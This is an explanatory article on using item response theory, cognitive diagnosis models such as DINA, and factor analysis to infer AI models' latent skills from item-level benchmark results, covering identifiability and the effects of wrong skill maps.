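# Inferring latent skills of AI systems from item-level results

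## Items, skills and the models that connect them

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with scored results. Its score is usually the share of questions that an AI model answered correctly. Researchers use the record of which questions a model got right to estimate the model's separate skills. Their methods come from psychometrics, the statistics of mental measurement, which developed around school examinations and psychological tests.

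In practice, someone must use a model's results on some tasks to judge how it would do on others. A firm may want to hand over part of its bookkeeping. A safety team may want to know whether a model could help build a weapon, but cannot test this directly. An average score can mislead both, as shown by a small invented example in which 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| | Item 1 (arithmetic) | Item 2 (arithmetic) | Item 3 (chemistry) | Item 4 (chemistry) | Average |
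|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

Models A and B have the same average, but their rows show that they suit different work. Suppose a fifth item asks how many grams of product a chemical reaction will yield, which takes both arithmetic and chemistry. Judged by their averages, A and B would be equally likely to get it right, at a middling level, but their rows suggest that both may fail, one because it is weak in arithmetic and the other because it is weak in chemistry.

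Without its last column, this table is a response matrix, with one row per model, one column per item, and a result in each cell. An item is any single question or task with a scored result, such as a multiple-choice question or a bug to repair in a software project. Arithmetic and chemistry are latent skills, which analysts can't observe directly and infer from patterns of right and wrong answers. The labels in the column headings form a skill map, a table of the skills each item requires, which psychometricians call a Q-matrix. A model's skill profile is its estimated level on each skill or, in some methods, a yes or no for whether it has mastered each one.

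Ties like the one between A and B occur in practice. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, with FinMA, a model specialized in finance, on questions about financial reports. The two models had similar overall accuracy, but GPT-4o tended to do better at calculations, such as the net change in cash, and FinMA at conceptual questions, such as identifying total equity.

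Three families of statistical methods infer latent skills from a response matrix. They differ mainly in the rule for how skills combine to produce an answer.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) predicts a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

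Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and $a_j$ is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With a discrimination of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below it 27%. With a discrimination of 2.3, the figures are 91% and 9%. Bulut (2026) found in *Model or Scaffold?* that 2.3 was the median discrimination for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects.

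*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that the fitting procedure estimates abilities and difficulties together from the matrix of results, so nobody has to supply the difficulties.

If every item has the same discrimination, the formula reduces to the Rasch model, in which the number of right answers carries all the information about ability, regardless of which items they were. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, concludes that reporting an average is justified only where this property holds. Under the Rasch model, A and B must receive the same ability. They can receive different abilities when discriminations differ, because a right answer on a sharply discriminating item counts for more. *Position* (2025) warns that readers can misinterpret such differences if nobody tells them which theory of ability produced the number.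 Sometimes the choice of model hardly matters for ranking. On SWE-bench Verified, the two-parameter version fitted better, but Bulut found that its ability estimates correlated .995 with those from the Rasch model.

Neither version can represent what the small table shows. With a single ability, the abler of two models has the better chance on every item, so A cannot lead in arithmetic while B leads in chemistry. Multidimensional IRT gives each model several abilities. In the form that Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, present,

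$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\Big(a_j\big(\textstyle\sum_k K_{jk}\,\theta_{ik}-b_j\big)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before, $\theta_{ik}$ is model $i$'s level on ability $k$, and $K_{jk}$ is the loading, or how strongly item $j$ depends on that ability.

Because the formula adds the contributions of different abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose the fifth item loads equally on arithmetic and chemistry, with each loading and the discrimination set to 1 and the difficulty set to 2. A model with levels 4 and −1 then has a 73% chance of success, and so does a model with levels 1.5 and 1.5. Psychometricians call such abilities compensatory. This assumption suits some tasks well. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives the example of recognizing a person by face or by voice, where either will do if the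 other fails. The assumption suits the chemical calculation badly, because skill at arithmetic can't supply a missing reaction equation.

All these formulas also require local independence, meaning that once the abilities are fixed, success on one item does not change the probability of success on another. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that items sharing a reading passage or a prompt template can violate this condition. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) adds other conditions that an ability estimate does not automatically meet, including the right number of dimensions and item parameters that hold across different groups of test-takers.

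### Cognitive diagnosis

A cognitive diagnosis model replaces levels of ability with a list of named skills, each mastered or not, and uses a skill map to connect them to items. The best-known member of the family is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" is the point: an item needs every skill that the map lists for it. Let $\alpha_{ik}$ be 1 if model $i$ has mastered skill $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $q_{jk}$ be 1 if item $j$ requires that skill. Then

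$$\eta_{ij}=\prod_k \alpha_{ik}^{\,q_{jk}},\qquad P(X_{ij}=1)=(1-s_j)^{\eta_{ij}}\,g_j^{\,1-\eta_{ij}}$$

The product $\eta_{ij}$ equals 1 if the model has all the required skills and 0 otherwise. The slip parameter $s_j$ is the chance that a model with all of them gets the item wrong. The guess parameter $g_j$ is the chance that a model lacking at least one of them gets it right.

If the fifth item has four options, with a guess of 0.25 and a slip of 0.1, a model with arithmetic but no chemistry has $\eta = 1 \times 0 = 0$ and succeeds 25% of the time. So does a model with chemistry but no arithmetic, or with neither skill. A model with both succeeds 90% of the time. Having only one of the two skills gives no benefit, unlike under the compensatory rule.

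Inferring skills from answers reverses the calculation. Suppose that all five items have these slip and guess values, and that before testing a model has a 50% chance of having each skill, independent of the other. Model A missed both chemistry items. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for a model with the skill and 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 for a model without it, so the chance that A has mastered chemistry is about 2%. Its two right answers in arithmetic give a 93% chance that it has mastered that skill. Model C got one chemistry item right and one wrong. Its chance of having mastered chemistry is only 32%, because a lucky guess and a failure without the skill are more likely than a success and a slip with it. Weighting the two success rates by these chances predicts a right answer on the fifth item 26% of the time for A and for B, and 45% of the time for C. This example is tiny and its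 parameters are invented. A real analysis has to estimate slips and guesses from the same matrix.

Other members of the family change the combination rule. In DINO, for instance, any one of the listed skills is enough.

The skill map is the part that takes the most work. Tamboli, Maddala and Minhaj (2026), in *Curriculum Brain*, say cognitive diagnosis is rare in schools because writing such maps by hand is laborious. For AI models, Kuang and colleagues had finance specialists write 210 questions and tag them with 70 accounting concepts. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, instead built a draft map by grouping questions with similar wording and solutions, then revised it using the answers of 2,765 models to 903 competition mathematics problems. Their draft has 28 skills, which allows 2²⁸, or about 268 million, different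 profiles. That is too many for older fitting procedures, which sum over every possible profile. Errors in either kind of map can carry over into the profiles.

### The linear factor model

Factor analysis starts from correlations. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the method explains the link by a smaller number of unobserved variables, the factors:

$$x_{ij}=\mu_j+\sum_k \lambda_{jk}f_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

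Model $i$'s score on test $j$ is the test's mean $\mu_j$, plus the model's standing $f_{ik}$ on each factor times the test's loading $\lambda_{jk}$ on it, plus a remainder $\varepsilon_{ij}$ specific to that model and test. With one factor and standardized scores, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. If the observed correlation is well above that, the two tests share something beyond the first factor, and the analyst may add a second.

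The method is closely related to IRT, which *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes as a set of latent factor models for categorical answers. IRT's S-shaped curve keeps predicted scores between 0 and 1, while a straight line can go outside that range, so analysts tend to use IRT for single items and keep the linear form for benchmark averages.

In exploratory factor analysis, the loadings are unconstrained, and the researcher names each factor after reading the tests that load on it. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first specifies a structure, for example that coding tests have zero loading on a language factor, and then checks whether the correlations fit it. *AI Cartography* (2026) argues for confirmatory analysis in AI evaluation because finding the main directions of variation does not reveal which abilities the tests measure.

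| Method | What the analyst supplies | What the fit estimates | How skills combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter IRT | Response matrix | One ability per model; difficulty and discrimination per item | There is only one |
| Multidimensional IRT | Response matrix; number of abilities | Several abilities per model; loadings, difficulty and discrimination per item | They add up, so one can offset another |
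| DINA | Response matrix; skill map, or a draft of one | Mastery or non-mastery of each skill; slip and guess per item | Every listed skill is necessary |
| Linear factor model | Scores, often benchmark averages; number of factors or a full structure | Loadings; each model's standing on the factors | They add up |

### From schoolchildren to AI models

Factor analysis is the oldest of the three. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he attributed this to a general factor, one on which nearly all tests load. (Most studies of AI models have likewise found that a few factors explain much of their performance.) The classic account of IRT is Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook on mental test scores, and Allan Birnbaum wrote its chapters on the logistic formula. Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced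 the skill map in 1983 in work on diagnosing pupils' misconceptions, and Brian Junker and Klaas Sijtsma described DINA under that name in 2001.

A school test typically has many pupils and a few dozen questions, whereas AI data have few models and many items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a companion chapter in the same textbook, lists response matrices with 48 models and 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with 7 models and 58,492 items for BBQ, a test of social bias. Each row holds one model's results, and a long row is good for estimating that model's ability. Long rows help little in estimating an item's difficulty and discrimination, which depend on the item's own column, because each column has only one entry per model.

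In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four tools for fitting item response models. They simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions, using item parameters and ability distributions from six real benchmarks. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster tools could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Bulut reports that the team also found 30 test-takers too few to recover item parameters well.

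A long list of models may contain fewer independent test-takers than it appears to. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, covers thousands of models, but Krumdick and colleagues point out that most are adaptations of a small set of base models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two related Llama models from Meta both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. It also found more agreement on errors among models with the same developer or architecture. A hundred variants of one model therefore provide much less information about an item than a hundred unrelated models would.

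The test-taker is not always clearly defined, either. A coding agent is a model inside a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, prompts and retries, and a leaderboard scores the two together. Bulut analyzed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified and at first attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model and 38% to the scaffold. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the two effects. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds were crossed, the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's 14%, with wide margins of error. An ability estimated from such a leaderboard therefore partly reflects the scaffold, which a user may not have.

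An AI model can attempt the same item many times from a clean start, so researchers can estimate its chance of success directly. This is an advantage over school data, where a pupil usually answers each question only once and a second attempt is influenced by the first. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, calls for five attempts at each task.

A more practical obstacle is access to item-level results. Every benchmark run produces them, but evaluators routinely discard them after computing the average, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). The paper introduces OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, though the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used average scores to place many benchmarks on one scale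 because item-level data were often unavailable. It acknowledges that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, even though no answers had changed.

Published files need checking as well. Only 41 of the SWE-bench runs that Bulut collected came with an overall score to compare with the task-by-task results, and two of those had broken files. One file marked every task as a failure, although the run's reported score was 69.6%.

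Item-level results are scarcest for hazardous capabilities, where the stakes are highest. Of the 84 benchmarks in Stanford AIMS Lab's collection, 69 have full item-level results. The collection includes the questions from WMDP, a set of 3,668 on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but no models' answers to them. Uplift studies are experiments that measure how much AI assistance improves people's performance at relevant tasks, and none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons has released its item-level data. More data is available for general safety benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyzes the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight such benchmarks.

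### Describing results and predicting them

All three families can summarize an existing response matrix. A linear model with two factors reproduces the twelve results in the invented table exactly, but it would do the same for any other twelve zeros and ones in a table with three rows, so the perfect fit is no evidence about the fifth item. To test a model's predictions, one has to estimate the skills from some results and then compare the forecasts with results not used in the estimate.

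Construct validity, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalized in 1955, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If models solve the two "arithmetic" items by recalling published answers, the items lack construct validity, even if models' results on them agree closely. Predictive validity is the degree to which an ability estimate predicts results that were not used to produce it. Krumdick and colleagues propose it as the standard for tests of general ability. They argue that a test for a particular job can be compared with performance in that job, but a general test has no single outcome to match, so it should be judged by how well it predicts results on a broad range of other tasks.

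A test can have either kind of validity without the other. If newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, almost any hard test will predict their results on other hard tests, even when its skill labels are wrong. A test that measures arithmetic well may be of little use for predicting chemistry results.

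## Mathematical results and simulations on wrong skill maps

The chances worked out earlier for Models A, B and C rested on the assumptions that the skill map was right and that the items could show which models had which skills. But a map written by hand or drafted by a language model may list the wrong skills, and some sets of items cannot reveal a particular skill however many models take the test. Psychometricians have proved theorems about when answers determine skills and maps, and have simulated exams with deliberately wrong maps to see how the skill profiles change.

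### When answers cannot reveal a skill

Take the invented example again and drop its two chemistry items. That leaves two arithmetic items and the fifth item, on the yield of a reaction, which needs both skills. Every item that needs chemistry now also needs arithmetic. With a guess rate of 0.25 and a slip rate of 0.1, DINA gives these chances of a right answer:

| Skills the model has | Arithmetic item | Reaction-yield item |
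|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chemistry only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic only | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first two rows are identical. Whatever answers $x$ a model without arithmetic gives, they are equally probable with and without chemistry, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds where they started:

$$\frac{P(\text{chemistry}\mid x,\ \text{no arithmetic})}{P(\text{no chemistry}\mid x,\ \text{no arithmetic})}=\frac{P(\text{chemistry}\mid \text{no arithmetic})}{P(\text{no chemistry}\mid \text{no arithmetic})}$$

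An analyst who assumed even odds before seeing the results would still assign even odds afterward, and a thousand more items of the same two types would not change that. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that no amount of data of this kind can determine a single answer.

Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2018), in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*, recall that in a much-studied set of schoolchildren's answers to fraction problems, DINA often classified pupils who got every item wrong as having most of the skills. A wrong skill map can cause such results, but so can the test design alone, when some skills appear only in items that also require others.

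Zhang and colleagues describe the problem by sorting profiles into equivalence classes, groups whose members have the same chance of success on every item. To find the classes, one lists all $2^K$ profiles of $K$ skills and groups those that would solve the same items if there were no slips or guesses. In their example, item 1 needs skill A, item 2 needs A and B, and item 3 needs B and C, so the eight profiles fall into five classes.

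| Profiles in the class | Items they can solve |
|---|---|
| None; B only; C only | None |
| B and C | Item 3 |
| A only; A and C | Item 1 |
| A and B | Items 1 and 2 |
| A, B and C | All three |

With enough test-takers, the answers show what share of test-takers belongs to each class, but never how that share is divided among the skill profiles in the class. If all eight profiles were equally common, this test would determine skill A for everyone, but leave B undetermined for three test-takers in eight and C for five in eight. Zhang and colleagues propose publishing such shares as a measure of a test's quality.

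Single-skill items remove the ambiguity. If an item needs only B, any two profiles that differ in B differ on that item. Without such an item, a test-taker whose only skill is B can't solve anything, and so shares a class with a test-taker who has no skills. DINA can therefore tell all profiles apart only if each skill has an item that needs it alone. Psychometricians call such a map complete. Zhang and colleagues concede that complete maps are often infeasible. It's hard to see how anyone could write a chemistry question that takes no reading, for instance, though this does no harm if every test-taker can read.

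Brown and Templin (2020), in *Modification indices for diagnostic classification models*, encountered this problem in a fractions test that 990 mathematics teachers had taken. The test covered four skills, but no item measured only the fourth, forming multiplicative comparisons, so DINA could not distinguish teachers who had only that skill from teachers who had none. They changed the map so that one item required only the fourth skill. An earlier analysis of the data with a more flexible model had supported this change.

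How much a set of items can reveal also depends on the rule for combining skills. Under DINO, any one listed skill is enough to solve an item, so if every item that lists B also lists A, the results can't show whether a test-taker who has A also has B. Under a rule that gives credit for each skill separately, a model with only chemistry would do better on the reaction-yield item than a model with neither skill, so the first two rows of the table above would differ.

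### Learning the map from the answers

The discussion so far assumed that the map was known and only the profiles had to be inferred. In *Theory of self-learning Q-matrix*, Liu, Xu and Ying (2013) asked whether the map could also be inferred from the answers. Their example has three items: 2 + 3, which needs addition; 5 × 2, which needs multiplication; and (2 + 3) × 2, which needs both. If nobody slips or guesses, the people who solve the third item are exactly those who solve both of the others. A map that listed only addition for the third item would imply that the same share of people solve it as solve the first, and the data would contradict this if some people could add but not multiply.

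Their method applies the same check to combinations of items. For each candidate map, it finds the mix of profiles that best reproduces the observed shares, then selects the map with the smallest mismatch. They proved that the method finds the right map as the number of test-takers grows, provided that there are no slips or guesses, the map is complete, each skill has at least two items, and every profile occurs in the population. They then extended the result to DINA.

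Gu and Xu (2018), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix*, found the minimum requirements for learning the map, the slip and guess rates and the mix of profiles all at once under DINA:

1. Each skill has an item that needs it alone.
2. After one such item per skill is set aside, no two skills appear in exactly the same remaining items.
3. At least three items need each skill.

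Three items are needed because two supply fewer numbers than there are unknowns. The first four items of the invented example are two on arithmetic and two on chemistry. If the two skills are independent, the chemistry items carry no information about arithmetic. The two arithmetic items can produce four answer patterns, whose frequencies sum to one, so they supply three numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of models with the skill, and a slip rate and a guess rate for each item. Three items would supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. Gu and Xu give an example with the same four-item layout. They set all slip and guess rates to 0.2, made the four skill profiles equally common, and found very different parameter values that gave identical probabilities for all 16 answer patterns.

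If the skills are correlated, the chemistry items also provide information about arithmetic. Writing $p_{10}$ for the share of test-takers with only the first skill, and so on, Gu and Xu proved that four items are enough to identify the parameters whenever $p_{01}p_{10}\neq p_{00}p_{11}$, that is, unless the skills are exactly independent. They call this generic identifiability, meaning that it fails only for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. Adding the reaction-yield item meets all three conditions outright, because each skill is then needed for three items.

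A test designer can check these conditions before giving the test. Gu and Xu (2017) had already shown in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* that, when the map is known in advance, the condition depends only on the map's structure.

Nobody can name the skills from the answers alone. Swapping two columns of the map, together with the matching entries in every profile, leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the data can show at most that some skill links items 1, 2 and 5. Somebody has to read those items to identify the skill as arithmetic. The answers also cannot separate two skills that always occur together. Liu and colleagues point out that if every test-taker has both skills or neither, nobody can tell whether an item requires the first, the second, or both.

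The theorems also describe what happens with unlimited test-takers, but real studies have few. The 2,765 models in the competition mathematics study described earlier could cover at most one in every 97,000 profiles possible under its draft map of 28 skills.

### Turning the axes

Multidimensional IRT, with its graded abilities, has a freedom that DINA lacks. Its predictions depend on a model's abilities only through a sum of products, each loading times the matching ability. Write the loadings of item $j$ as a vector $\mathbf{k}_j$ and the abilities of model $i$ as $\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$. For any rotation $\mathbf{R}$,

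$$(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{k}_j)^\top(\mathbf{R}\boldsymbol{\theta}_i)=\mathbf{k}_j^\top\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{R}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_i=\mathbf{k}_j^\top\boldsymbol{\theta}_i$$

because a rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing. One can turn the axes of the skill space through any angle, turn the loadings with them, and get the same probability for every answer. Here is the earlier model with level 4 in arithmetic and −1 in chemistry, before and after a turn of 45 degrees and with one of the new axes flipped, which is equally harmless:

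| | Arithmetic, chemistry | Overall strength, arithmetic over chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| The model's levels | 4, −1 | 2.12, 3.54 |
| Loadings of an arithmetic item | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Loadings of a chemistry item | 0, 1 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Loadings of the reaction-yield item | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |

The sums of products are 4, −1 and 3 in both columns, apart from rounding. But on the original axes the reaction-yield item mixes two skills, while after the rotation it measures only one and the arithmetic item mixes two. Requiring the abilities to be uncorrelated and equally spread out doesn't determine the axes, because the abilities still meet both conditions after a rotation. The linear factor model allows the same rotations for the same reason.

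Analysts can stop the factor axes from rotating by fixing enough loadings at zero, for example by declaring that item 1 does not depend on chemistry. A skill map supplies these zeros, and a wrong zero fixes the axes in the wrong place. Without such zeros, analysts choose a rotation by convention, usually one in which each test loads strongly on few factors. Every rotation gives the same predictions for unseen answers, so accurate predictions are not evidence for one set of skill names over another. DINA avoids this problem, but only by assuming that each skill is either mastered or not, which rules out the intermediate values a rotation would produce.

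### What different errors do to a profile

Now suppose that the map is wrong. An item needs skills A and B, and the map lists only A. Models with both skills succeed 90% of the time and all others 20%. Half of all models have B, independently of A. A model with a 50% prior chance of having A fails the item. An analyst who trusts the map and keeps the two success rates fixed will compute

$$P(A\mid \text{fail})=\frac{0.5\times 0.1}{0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.8}\approx 0.11$$

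But half of the models with A lack B, so models with A really fail 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 45% of the time. The true figure is

$$P(A\mid \text{fail})=\frac{0.5\times 0.45}{0.5\times 0.45+0.5\times 0.8}=0.36$$

In practice, analysts estimate slip and guess rates from the data. If other items establish which models have A, the fit will show that 45% of those models fail this item, and the map's error will appear as a slip rate of 0.45. The estimated chance that a model has A after one failure is then correct, at 36%. The estimate becomes wrong again when several items share the omission, because DINA treats each failure by a model with A as an independent slip, whereas the failures of a model without B have a single cause. After failures on five such items, the false map with its slip rate of 0.45 gives the model a 5% chance of having A, while the true chance is 33%.

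Listing a skill that an item doesn't need raises the item's estimated guess rate. If an item needs only A but the map lists A and B, the fit treats successes by models with A but not B as guesses. Using the wrong rule for combining skills distorts the estimates in similar ways. The table shows what a fit would report for one item, assuming a success rate of 0.9 for models that have what the item requires and 0.2 for those that don't, with the four skill profiles equally common.

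| Error | Apparent slip rate | Apparent guess rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Needs A and B; map lists only A | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Needs only A; map lists A and B | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Either skill is enough; fitted as if both were needed | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Both skills needed; fitted as if either were enough | 0.57 | 0.20 |

A superfluous skill still distorts the estimates when the guess rate is inflated. One right answer on the item in the third row raises the estimated probability that the system has skill B from 50% to 61%, although success on that item doesn't depend on B.

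Maps can also divide skills wrongly. If a map merges arithmetic and chemistry into one "quantitative science" skill, Models A and B from the first table, which each answered two of four items correctly, both get a 19% chance of having it. Like the average, this estimate doesn't show how they differ. Splitting one skill in two can instead create a false difference. If the two arithmetic items test the same skill but the map labels them separately, a model that solves one and slips on the other gets a 78% chance of having the first "skill" and a 12% chance of having the second, although the difference is entirely noise.

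Some merged skills cannot be detected from how well the model fits. Suppose that every item listed under A also needs B. The model can then match the answers perfectly, with a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and its only error is that the skill labelled "A" is A and B together.

### How much accuracy the simulations lose

In a simulation, the researcher chooses a true skill map and true skill profiles and generates answers from them. The researcher then alters the map, fits a model using the altered version, and counts how many test-takers are assigned their true profile.

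Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, did this for DINA with four independent skills and a test covering all 15 combinations of them. They changed one entry for each item so that certain combinations disappeared from the map. Slip rates came out too high for items that had lost a skill, and guess rates too high for items that had gained one, as in the table above. The misclassified test-takers were concentrated in the groups whose skill combinations had disappeared. Average accuracy can hide these errors, since the map may work well for most test-takers but badly for those whose unusual profiles are of interest.

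Oka and Okada (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts*, simulated conditions closer to those of AI evaluation, with 20, 40 or 160 test-takers. Their tests had 20 or 40 items and four or five skills. Sharp items had slip and guess rates between 0 and 0.15, and noisy items between 0.25 and 0.4. They altered none, 10% or 20% of the map's entries at random, with as many omissions as additions, and generated 100 data sets for each condition. The table gives their results for DINA with maximum-likelihood fitting, averaged over sample sizes and numbers of skills. The main figure is the share of test-takers whose whole profile was classified correctly, with the share of single skills classified correctly in brackets.

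| Test | Correct map | 10% of entries wrong | 20% of entries wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sharp items | 85.6% (95.9%) | 76.8% (93.5%) | 58.1% (87.9%) |
| 40 sharp items | 95.0% (98.7%) | 88.6% (97.2%) | 77.9% (94.4%) |
| 20 noisy items | 23.4% (68.1%) | 20.5% (67.0%) | 17.7% (65.3%) |
| 40 noisy items | 32.5% (73.8%) | 27.3% (71.8%) | 22.5% (69.3%) |

Accuracy falls much more for whole profiles than for single skills, because one wrong skill makes the whole profile wrong. With 28 skills and independent errors, 95.9% accuracy per skill would leave about 31% of profiles entirely correct, and 87.9% would leave under 3%. Someone who wants to know about only one skill can tolerate errors that make the full profile useless.

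Item quality mattered even more than the accuracy of the map. Sharp items with a fifth of the map wrong gave much better results than noisy items with a perfect map. More items also helped. With a tenth of the entries wrong, 40 sharp items did slightly better than 20 with none wrong. This is encouraging for AI benchmarks, which have thousands of items, but the results may not carry over. Oka and Okada placed their errors at random and never changed the single-skill items, so every altered map stayed complete. A person or program that overlooks a skill will probably overlook it in many items, and more items of the same kind then add to the false evidence, as the five failures above did.

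The loss of accuracy also depended on how skills combine. Oka and Okada generated and fitted data under an additive rule, where each mastered skill raises the chance of success. With a fifth of the skill map's entries wrong, whole-profile accuracy on 40 sharp items fell from 97.2% to 91.4%, a much smaller drop than under DINA. This comparison doesn't show what happens when analysts fit the wrong rule, because the fitted rule always matched the one that generated the data.

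Other simulations found similar effects. Brown and Templin report that Choi and colleagues (2010) found omitted skills particularly harmful, and that Kunina-Habenicht, Rupp and Wilhelm (2012), with 25 or 50 items and 1,000 or 10,000 test-takers, also found lower accuracy under wrong maps. A dissertation, *Theoretical and practical considerations for implementing diagnostic classification models*, found in its own simulation that wrong maps caused a large share of people to be misclassified. Adding test-takers can't be relied on to correct for a wrong map, because the estimates converge more closely on the values that best fit that map.

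### Finding the errors

A slip rate of 0.45 on an otherwise easy item suggests that the skill map may be wrong, but an analyst needs enough test-takers to estimate the rate reliably. In Oka and Okada's simulations with 20 test-takers and 20 sharp items, the typical error in DINA's estimated slip rates was 0.19, larger than the highest true rate of 0.15.

Modification indices make the search systematic. The analyst fits the model with the current map, then calculates for each blank entry how steeply the likelihood of the observed answers would start to rise if the item were allowed to depend on the missing skill. The index is the square of this slope, divided by the slope's sampling variance. A large value means that filling in the entry should improve the fit by more than chance would. The analyst doesn't have to refit the model for each candidate, which saves a great deal of computing. Since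 having a skill should never lower the chance of success, Brown and Templin adapted the test to count only slopes in the expected direction.

They tried the indices on simulated tests of 30 items and three skills, with 1,000 repetitions per condition. In one experiment, an item needed two skills but the map listed only one. The index for the missing skill's own effect caught the omission in 86% of repetitions with 500 test-takers and 99% with 1,000, even when the items were weak. On weak items, test-takers who had mastered all the needed skills succeeded 62% of the time, and those who had mastered none succeeded 18% of the time. The detection rates include a strict correction for the 105 additions an analyst might test. With items that separated these groups more sharply, the index caught the omission in every repetition. In another experiment, the map had one superfluous entry and one omission,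 and a stepwise procedure restored the true map at least 97.6% of the time. The procedure first removed the superfluous entry with a Wald test, which checks whether an estimated effect differs from zero, and then used the indices to find the omission. However, they knew which two items to examine, and the rest of the map was correct.

A wrong combination rule was much harder to detect. Brown and Templin generated answers to a weak item with success rates of 18%, 32% and 62% for test-takers with none, one and both of the needed skills, then fitted DINA, which allows no partial credit. With correction for 30 tests, the indices detected the error only about 10% of the time with 1,000 test-takers and about 73% with 5,000. DINA had reduced the discrepancy by fitting a single guess rate of about 25% for everyone who lacked at least one of the skills. All of these samples are large by the standards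 of AI evaluation. The MMLU-Pro matrix mentioned earlier has 48 models, about a tenth of the smallest sample.

On the real fractions test, Brown and Templin examined 148 possible additions to the map. Ten passed the corrected threshold, amounting to six new entries. One of these was for an item with a single listed skill. Only 40% of the teachers with that skill were expected to answer the item correctly, an apparent slip rate of 60%, which a second required skill would explain. Specialists in mathematics education would need to judge whether each of the six entries reflects a skill the item really requires. Drawing on the literature on factor models, Brown and Templin also warn that each round of revision can fit accidents of the sample, so the revised map may fail on new test-takers.

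*Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) applied such a review to three physics tests. Content experts wrote the maps, DINA fits produced suggested changes, and three coders adopted a change only when they all agreed. They changed few entries, which the paper presents as support for the original maps. This is weak support, because a procedure that starts from the experts' map and requires unanimous agreement for every change will rarely move far from that map.

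Other methods don't need a starting map. Li, Ma and Xu (2020), in *Learning Large Q-matrix by Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, train a two-layer network with answers in one layer and unobserved skills in the other. A connection of zero between an item and a skill means that the item doesn't need that skill. In a simulation with five independent skills and 2,000 test-takers, the method recovered the map with more than 86% accuracy, against 71.2% for an earlier method. The method is fast and the result is impressive, but if the accuracy counts single entries, up to 14% of them are wrong. Oka and Okada found that whole-profile accuracy fell sharply on short tests at error rates of 10% to 20%. *Performance of the Q-Matrix Validation Methods in the DINA Model* compared two methods for repairing existing maps and found that larger samples helped both, while the share of wrong entries had little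 or no effect on how well they recovered the map.

Overall tests of fit are cruder and check only whether anything is wrong. *Posterior Predictive Model Checking for the Diagnostic Input Noisy and Gate Model* (Alagoz Ekici, 2012) reports simulations in which overall indices did not detect small errors in the maps, though one detected errors when 5% or more of the entries were wrong. Indices for single items helped locate the errors. Neither kind of index detected when the assumed relationship among the skills was wrong.

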